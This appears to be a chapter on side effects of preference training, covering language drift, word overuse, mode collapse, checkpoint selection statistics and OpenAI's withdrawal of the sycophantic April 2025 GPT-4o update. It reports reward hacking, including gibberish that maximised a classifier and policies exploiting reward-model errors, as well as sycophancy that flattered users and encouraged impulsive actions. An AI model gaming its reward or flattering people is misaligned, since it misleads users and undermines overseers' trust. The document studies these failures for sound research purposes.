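In the early cases, the reward depended on a task and not on the English used to do it. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. The programs first imitated human negotiations, then practiced against each other for a reward based on the items they won. When both kept learning, their messages drifted from human language. The researchers therefore held one program fixed and trained the other on the human dialogues for one update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

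In 2019, Lee, Cho and Kiela found a similar problem in translation. One model turned French into English, another turned that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. The German improved while the English got worse. Rewarding English to which a language model assigned high probability kept it grammatical, but words could still lose their meanings. Tying the English to pictures helped preserve those meanings.

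The gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a KL penalty hardly depended on the prompt. The policy continued three unrelated passages from novels with almost the same string, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The average score was about 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance of being positive according to the sentiment classifier that supplied the reward.

They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being unpredictable. The output became more varied but no more sensible, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps explain why the bonus failed:

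$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

A KL penalty combines the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)$, with the average log-probability of its answers under the reference model. An entropy bonus includes only $H(\pi)$. The log-probability term makes the KL penalty large for gibberish, since the reference model gives such text a tiny probability.

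The experiments with human labelers also needed the KL penalty to keep the text coherent. Researchers asked labelers to choose the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in another, without asking them to judge whether the text made sense or followed from the passage. In the simplest version of the experiment, all the candidates came from a model already trained on novels, so most were readable, and the comparisons gave the reward model little chance to learn that gibberish is bad.

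This division of work was efficient because labelers could concentrate on one quality. But it makes the reference model the standard for good prose, and it fails if the penalty is too weak.

A KL penalty isn't always necessary for fluency. Wang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade without one, using a large reward model trained on judgments of overall quality, which presumably gave incoherent answers low scores. The penalty matters most when the reward doesn't measure fluency, as in the story task.

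### Small habits cost almost nothing

A policy can develop a noticeable habit without moving far from the reference model. Suppose the reference model uses a particular word in one answer in 10,000, and the policy uses it in one answer in 100. This change alone adds only 0.036 nats of KL divergence. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is less than 0.004 points of reward.

The KL penalty is also small when the policy repeats something the reference model already produced often. If the reference model opens a story in a certain way 40% of the time and the policy always does, this adds $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats, to the KL divergence and lowers the reward by 0.09 points. Always using an opening that the reference model used 1% of the time would add 4.6 nats.

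The happy stories from 2019 look like a case of this. Ziegler and colleagues printed nine sample continuations from the original model and nine from the policy trained on human judgments. Seven of the trained policy's continuations mention a smile, and none of the original model's do. In one passage, three characters walk up to a police counter, and in all three of the trained policy's continuations the constable smiles at them. Each continuation is fluent, and a smile is a sensible way to make 24 tokens happier, so the repetition is noticeable only when someone reads several side by side.

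### Do people prefer the words that models overuse?

Soon after chatbots became popular, readers noticed them overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate", and some blamed human feedback. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this explanation in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

They took 9,853 research abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and cut each one in half. Two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model then wrote the missing halves. One was the base model, and the other had gone through instruction training, safety training and DPO.

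| Word | Uses per million words, base model | Uses per million words, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The published increase of 8,342% for "nuanced" is not a reliable measure of size, because it starts from a rate of 0.6 per million, or one or two uses in the whole sample. The trained model used the word more than 100 times, though, so the rise is real. "Radar" is on the list because several abstracts were about radar and only the trained model mentioned it in its continuations. The trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more than the human authors had.

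The comparison can't isolate preference training, because the two models differ in other ways. Juzek and Ward therefore tested which words people prefer. They had the trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and threw out versions containing the most notorious words, including "delve". They then chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but differed greatly in their use of the other suspect words. AI companies often hire labelers in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people there, 90% of them in Africa. They excluded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

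This is a small preference, and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test gives $p < 0.01$, but it treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its estimate is again 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 55% and includes no preference at all. (The paper reports a $z$ of 33 for this estimate, but that compares it with zero instead of one half.)

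The result for "nuanced" was also in the opposite direction. People chose the version with more suspect words 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that the word may have begun to stand out.

Even a real preference of 52.4% would explain only part of the overuse. It corresponds to a reward gap of 0.10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the wordier version by about 2.6. That factor covers all the suspect words in an abstract together, whereas the rate of "nuanced" alone rose more than eightyfold. Juzek and Ward consider it possible that labelers who skim unfamiliar text rely on such words more than these participants did. Human feedback is a plausible contributor to word overuse, but the experiment doesn't establish it as the main cause.

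### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a better-documented habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

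The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The instructions accounted for some of this, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built this reward, so the case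 is evidence about rewards for style in general, not about human labelers.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The rate in those samples started much lower.

OpenAI describes a loop that could carry the habit further. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the playful answers contain a distinctive word, so the policy starts using that word more often. Developers then include some of its outputs in the supervised fine-tuning data, and the next model learns the word as part of good writing. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

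OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt that Codex gives the model.

The account is persuasive about the reward's role but less complete about how the habit spread. Parallel increases with and without the Nerdy instructions are consistent with transfer from one setting to the other, but reused outputs could also have raised both at once. Retraining the same model without the reward, and again without the reused outputs, would show how much each contributed. The reward may also have scored playfulness correctly, since a goblin metaphor often is more playful. The problem was that the model kept earning reward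 for one easy way of being playful, no matter how often it had already used it.

Reused text can give a model a habit without any such reward. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno on an open model that kept writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias. They traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

### Where variety is lost

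Papers usually call a loss of variety in a model's answers "mode collapse". Unlike the collapse of a training run, it can be gradual, and each answer can be good on its own. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model continued the opening "Without a goodbye," three times and each time wrote "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold".

They also measured variety at successive stages of training for Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. For each poem prompt, they embedded the continuations, averaged the cosine similarity between pairs, and subtracted the average from 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO each roughly halved the score, to 20.8% and 10.8%.

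Other models lose variety at other stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the stage with the largest loss differs between model families, and some models are more varied than the human data they should match. Some of a base model's variety comes from irrelevant and badly written answers, so a fall in the variety score is a problem only if good answers disappear.

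### A taste for the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace much of the loss to the labels. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If labelers do too, they will favor conventional answers even when unusual ones are just as good. The researchers call this typicality bias and write the learned reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \epsilon(x)$$

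where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise. The reference model's probability stands in for typicality, because the model learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, only the power $\gamma$ matters. Suppose the reference model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%.

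The researchers looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset with human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

This is good evidence that raters favored probable text, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and the more probable one may also be clearer or more relevant. The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because they use log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token log-probability equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, that makes $\gamma$ about 1.06, not 6.7. Whole answers can differ by tens of nats,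 so even 1.06 has some effect, but much less than the estimates seem to imply.

### Narrowing that needs no biased labels

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective narrows output by itself. At the optimum, the relative probability of two answers is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

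With $\beta = 0.001$, which some developers use, an advantage of 0.01 points multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. The policy then effectively gives a single answer, and a perfect optimizer would only make it do so sooner.

When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential term is 1, and the odds between them stay the same as under the reference model. Training therefore can't help a good answer that was rare to begin with catch up to an equally rewarded common one, whatever the value of $\beta$.

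The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty prevents this kind of collapse shows only that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. An answer with a 1 in 22,000 chance meets that condition, but people using the model would almost never see it. The two papers use the same formula but reach opposite conclusions because they define collapse differently.

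*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to how probabilities change during training. In a simplified model, the log of the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate $p_i a_i - p_j a_j$, where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two good outcomes have probabilities of 40% and 30% and a reward of 1, and a bad one has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.7, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.3. The log odds between them change at a rate of $0.12 - 0.09 = 0.03$, so the more common outcome pulls ahead although it is no better.

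The claim that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards goes too far. If every outcome gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards produce no update. The pull toward collapse also weakens as the bad outcomes disappear, and a KL penalty counteracts it by pulling the model back toward the reference model's probabilities. The mechanism seems most relevant to the many recent training recipes that omit this penalty.

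### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations are compatible, since labelers' taste for typical text can create a reward gap that the objective then magnifies. But they suggest different remedies. The developer should correct the labels or the reward model if the problem comes from labelers' taste, but correcting the labels won't be enough if it comes from the objective.

Both explanations predict that output narrows as $\beta$ falls, so observing this doesn't distinguish them. A better test uses answers that careful judges consider equally good. Suppose the reference model gives one of these answers ten times as often as another. If their learned rewards are also equal, GX-Chen and colleagues predict that the trained policy will still give it ten times as often. With typicality bias and $\gamma = 2$, the policy would give it 100 times as often.

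The training process could also widen the odds between common and rare answers, so the test needs a control in which a program, rather than labelers, rewards every correct answer equally. If common answers still become more likely relative to rare ones, labelers' taste can't be the reason. A developer could also estimate the typicality term, subtract it from the reward, and retrain with the same $\beta$, so that any variety that returned would be due to the correction.

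Neither explanation accounts for the first halving in Tulu, which happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference comparisons. A policy may also learn a narrow style from its fine-tuning examples.

### Hidden variety and lost variety

Some of the variety missing from a model's output is still in the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose uniformly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the most likely option led by more than 14 nats. Doubling the sampling temperature cuts a 14-nat lead to 7 nats, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1.

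Zhang, Yu and colleagues get around this with a prompt. They ask for five answers together with the probability of each, which they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this raised measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompts. For Tulu after DPO, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also noticed the difference:

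| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

Training can also damage a model's ability to give an alternative answer on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models toward one side of questions on cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The trained side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers. With more training, or a weaker constraint to stay close to the base model, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. They had mostly stopped recognizing which answer expressed that side, and few of their failures were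 refusals. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and left their default views mostly unchanged.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one-sided data, so ordinary preference training should do less damage. But their results are a reason to test a model with requests for unusual styles and views as well as neutral prompts.

### How to detect each change

KL divergence rises both when the text becomes gibberish and when it becomes monotonous. Developers can't distinguish these problems from KL divergence alone, but they can by tracking its two parts, cross-entropy and entropy, separately.

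| Change | Log-probability under the reference model | Entropy | Most useful extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stops being language | Falls sharply | Rises or falls | Reading samples |
| A new habit | Barely changes | Barely changes | Word rates |
| Less variety | Usually rises | Falls | Similarity between answers to one prompt |

To compare word rates, the developer runs the old and new models on the same prompts and counts how many answers contain each word. Counting answers instead of uses keeps one answer about radar from distorting the result. If $a$ and $b$ answers contain the word in two samples of equal size, $(a-b)/\sqrt{a+b}$ is a rough test statistic. With 10,000 words to check, about 500 would pass a cutoff of 2 in either direction by chance, but fewer than one would pass a cutoff of 4. The developer should repeat the count for each product setting, since an average over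 all of ChatGPT would have hidden much of the Nerdy personality's habit. For any word that stands out, the developer can follow OpenAI's audit and compare the reward for answers with and without the word on the same task.

Ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts are enough to measure variety by averaging the similarity of the answers' embeddings over the 45 pairs per prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking entropy, the share of distinct word sequences, and the spread of rewards, and treats a simultaneous fall in all three as a sign of collapse. The spread of rewards also narrows when bad answers disappear, so evaluators should check answer quality too.

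### Repairs

The usual repairs for text that drifts away from ordinary language are a stronger KL penalty or regular training on human text, as in the negotiation experiments. The InstructGPT researchers mixed updates on ordinary pretraining text into PPO to recover scores that RLHF had lowered on standard language tests, and this worked better than raising $\beta$. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about abilities than about style.

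Language mixing needs a specific rule, especially in models that reason before answering. Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning before sending an answer to the reward model, so its score couldn't discourage switching languages in the reasoning. Their rule covers both the reasoning and the answer, and gives a response that mixes languages the lowest reward in the batch minus 10. They set the penalty relative to the batch because the reward model's scores have no lower limit, so a fixed penalty might not be the worst score.

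Such a large penalty can make GRPO reinforce poor answers that avoid it. Suppose three English answers score 2, 1 and 0, and a fourth mixes languages and gets −12. The English answers' advantages become 0.75, 0.57 and 0.40, so training reinforces even the worst of them. Without the fourth answer, the advantages would be 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Normalizing the English answers separately and giving the mixed one a fixed negative advantage avoids this. The rule also needs exceptions, because a correct reply to an English question about how to say something in Japanese contains Japanese.

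To get rid of a habit, the developer should remove the reward behind it and clean the data that later models will learn from. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests that doing this late lets the habit carry over into the next model. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* mentions pipelines that remove stock phrases such as "Certainly" from training data. Deleting every example that contains a suspect word is crude because it also removes legitimate uses, such as ordinary mentions of frogs. Reducing the word to its rate in human writing keeps those uses.

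Most methods for restoring variety change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but improbable answers until all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is one tenth as likely as another under the reference model needs a bonus of $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or 0.23. They report more variety with no loss of quality. However, the bonus goes to unusual answers, and these are where the scores of a reward model trained on noisy preferences are least reliable.

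Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. If six of eight samples reach one correct result and two reach another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each of the six and 4 for each of the two. The method suits molecules or numerical answers, which are easy to match. Two essays are almost never identical, so each would count as a separate outcome and the correction would have no effect unless someone first grouped similar essays.

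### When preference training improves the prose

Preference training can also reduce flaws such as repetition. Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalize redundancy, and the resulting summarizers repeated themselves very little, even though they copied heavily from the source.

Wang and colleagues also saw shorter, less repetitive answers after Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of programming problems rose from 56.7% to 67.3%. The same stage lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 66.3% to 45.5%, partly because the qualities people like can conflict with strict formatting rules. Human preferences may not be the only cause of the shorter answers. Training cut responses off at about 12,000 tokens, and those that hadn't finished reasoning by then usually got low scores, which rewarded shorter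 answers regardless of what the labelers preferred.

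## Choosing a checkpoint and deciding on release

A training run produces a series of checkpoints. Most are better than the starting model in some ways and worse in others, as Nemotron-Cascade was after its RLHF stage. The developer has to pick one and decide whether it should replace the model people already use. The judges they rely on for this make the same kinds of errors as the labelers did.

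### How much a win rate can tell

The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer the new model's answer. For a win rate $w$ over $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% interval is roughly

$$w \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

Ziegler and colleagues used 1,024 comparisons for their final evaluations. With that many comparisons, a win rate of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 58%, so the new model is probably ahead, but perhaps only slightly.

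Random errors by the judges pull the win rate toward 50%. With a flip rate of 16%, a true win rate of 60% would be observed as $0.16 + 0.68 \times 0.60$, or about 57%. An observed 55% corresponds to a true win rate of about 57%, with an interval of 53% to 62% if the flip rate is exactly right. The last two columns of the table give the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the standard 5% significance level.

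| True win rate | Appears as, with 16% flips | Comparisons needed, no flips | Comparisons needed, 16% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.8% | 190 | 420 |
| 55% | 53.4% | 780 | 1,690 |
| 52% | 51.4% | 4,900 | 10,600 |

More comparisons don't correct a bias that the judges share. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 55% of the votes because it writes longer answers and the judges prefer them. With 100,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is 54.7% to 55.3%, so that model looks clearly better even though it isn't.

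The formula also assumes independent comparisons. Ten judgments on each of about 100 prompts aren't independent, because some prompts suit one model. If judgments on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,024 judgments collected this way give only as much precision as about 280 on separate prompts, and the margin of error nearly doubles to 6 points.

Picking the best-scoring checkpoint adds another error. If eight checkpoints are equally good and each gets 1,024 comparisons, the highest win rate will be about 2 points too high on average, for the same reason that best-of-16 sampling picks inflated scores. With 200 comparisons each, it will be about 5 points too high. Retesting only the chosen checkpoint on new prompts gives an estimate without this inflation.

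Safety tests usually mark each answer as acceptable or not, and the old and new models answer the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares such marks with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which the two models' marks differ. Suppose the new model fails 50 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 30 that the old one failed. The p-value is the chance that 80 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, which is about 3%.

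A drop in score can be real even if it isn't statistically significant. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 on avoiding hateful content, down from 0.904 for GPT-5.3 Instant, and OpenAI called the two comparable because the difference wasn't significant. If a drop of nearly 8 points isn't significant, the test probably has too few prompts. For a release decision, it is safer to set the largest acceptable drop in advance, say 3 points, and require the confidence interval for the change to exclude anything worse.

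### One model or a whole method

These intervals describe one pair of trained models and leave out the variation between training runs. For example, the 2019 Reddit summarizer trained on 60,000 labels had a 40% win rate against the one trained on 30,000. With 1,024 posts, the interval is 37% to 43%, so the choice of posts can't explain the result, and this particular 60,000-label model was worse by the labelers' standards.

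Ziegler and colleagues trained each model only once, so the result doesn't show that the extra labels did harm. The same 60,000-label model beat a 15,000-label one 79% of the time. On news articles the pattern reversed, and the 60,000-label model won 62% of comparisons with the 30,000-label model and 47% with the 15,000-label one.

Training with several seeds shows this variation. Suppose three runs of a new recipe win 54%, 58% and 62% of their comparisons with the current model. Pooling their 3,072 comparisons gives 58% with a margin of less than 2 points, while treating the three runs as the sample gives an interval from 48% to 68%. The wide interval is the one to use for predicting how the recipe will do next time, because the narrow one covers only these three models. A single run can be enough to justify a release, which concerns one set of weights, but a team that wants to adopt the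 recipe for later models needs several seeds.

### Judges who took no part in the training

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it. Success shows only that the model has fitted those people's judgments, and training rewards it for exploiting quirks in how the labelers work. They did so anyway, using the same labeling company and instructions, and published samples so readers could judge for themselves.

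They also calculated ROUGE, the measure of word overlap with human-written summaries. The table compares it with the labelers' choices for the 60,000-label model.

| Compared with | Labelers preferring the 60,000-label model, Reddit | ROUGE, Reddit | Labelers preferring the 60,000-label model, news | ROUGE, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000-label model | 40% | 11.2 vs. 11.0 | 62% | 28.7 vs. 27.0 |
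| 15,000-label model | 79% | 11.2 vs. 10.1 | 47% | 28.7 vs. 29.6 |
| Supervised model | 97% | 11.2 vs. 11.9 | 80% | 28.7 vs. 31.1 |
| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 80% | 11.2 vs. 12.5 | 74% | 28.7 vs. 31.6 |

ROUGE and the labelers' preferences give the same winner in three of the four comparisons in the first two rows, but in none of those in the last two. There, the labelers preferred the model that had learned only from labelers, while the models that had also learned from human-written summaries had higher ROUGE scores. Models did best on the measure that most resembled their training, so neither measure could settle which summaries were better. The researchers settled that by checking each summary's accuracy themselves.

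Checking against a second reward model takes fewer resources. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against only one of them. If the scores from the model used in training keep rising after the other model's scores have stopped, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the model used in training. The method can't detect a habit that the labelers share, because both reward models learn it.

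OpenAI applied the same principle to jailbreak testing, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that it hadn't used to generate training data. It also built some of its alignment tests after training had finished. Independent tests can still have bugs. Nearly three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because the evaluation had been misconfigured.

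### How well the judges track one another

New human raters are the natural first choice, but they agree only moderately with the people who set the task (on 63% to 77% of pairs in the early studies), and they miss errors they lack the time or material to check. Experts can catch more of these errors, but few experts are available, and their general impressions are hard to weigh against a numerical score.

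Model judges are fast and can look things up. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a grading model with web access marked factual errors in answers, and people who independently checked the claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the model tended to catch more of the real errors. This is a good reason to use the model to check facts, but 75% agreement would be poor if most of the claims were true, and OpenAI doesn't report what share were.

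For overall preference, the evidence is less favorable. Lambert reports that preference training reliably raises scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, where a language model judges chatbot answers, but without proportional gains in real use or on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers. For example, in April 2024 a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but the result didn't hold up in real use.

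Developers can also train models to win the human votes on Arena. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had placed second there, based on an experimental version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower when Arena tested it.

Judges of all kinds tend to prefer longer answers, so some benchmarks now adjust for length. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, grades each answer against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much extra length raises scores. It now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below.

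| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.3 Instant's raw score was 2.9 points lower than GPT-5.1 Instant's, but the adjustment removes the difference. It also cuts GPT-5.5 Instant's gain over GPT-5.3 Instant from 3.0 points to 1.8. However, the adjustment penalizes padding and necessary warnings equally, so developers should report both raw and adjusted scores and investigate whenever the two rank models differently.

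None of these judges is good enough to decide alone. When they disagree, the choice depends on what the model is for. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released a checkpoint that did better at mathematics, code and reasoning instead of the ones that model judges rated highest for chat.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew is the best-documented case of a release that passed its tests and still went wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gave details of the update's training and the decision to release it.

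GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI built these updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This update changed how user feedback was used, as well as memory and the freshness of the data. The changes included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

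Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

A small change in weights can cause this. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that an honest answer is 0.2 points above a flattering one on the main reward but 0.5 points below it on user feedback. Raising the weight on feedback from 0.3 to 0.5 turns the honest answer's overall lead of 0.05 into a deficit of 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy goes from choosing the honest answer 62% of the time to choosing it 38% of the time.

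Before release, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks:

- **Automated tests** of abilities and behavior on fixed prompts generally looked good.
- **Safety tests**, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **User trials** gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** talked with the model at length. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

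OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an example Lambert quotes, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

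Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. The criticism is fair, but the experts hadn't identified the fault, and a company that stopped every launch when a few testers felt uneasy would release very little. The user trial was the weaker point. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial scored by their ratings, however many people take part. The expert testers were the only judges who didn't share this bias. Their unease should have led to a quick, specific test, such as varying the user's stated opinion.

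OpenAI said it would start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to spot checks. It would offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction more heavily.

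### What OpenAI tested for afterward

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the training as well as the tests, scoring answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and using the score as a reward. The main chat model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test score. If it did, part of the improvement could come from the model fitting that grader's quirks. Early measurements on real traffic are more convincing. They show sycophancy down 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, though they also depend on how sycophancy is defined.

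OpenAI then widened its tests to related harms. In October 2025, it reported work with more than 170 mental health experts on recognizing distress. By the release of GPT-5.1 the next month, it had added mental health and emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard checks before release. Sycophancy remained a concern. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, replaced it four weeks later with a version that a research lead described as better on sycophancy, among other things.

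OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports safety scores for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but no separate score for sycophancy. It also describes a release decision much like the one in 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test with simulated users, but trials with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

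Both results could be right, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But user trials are poor at detecting rare harms. If a bad response occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and an update doubles the rate, a trial with 100,000 conversations on each model would produce about 10 bad responses from the old model and 20 from the new one, a difference that often wouldn't be statistically significant. So when a model fails a test for a rare and serious harm, a user trial that finds no problem is weak grounds for dismissing the failure.

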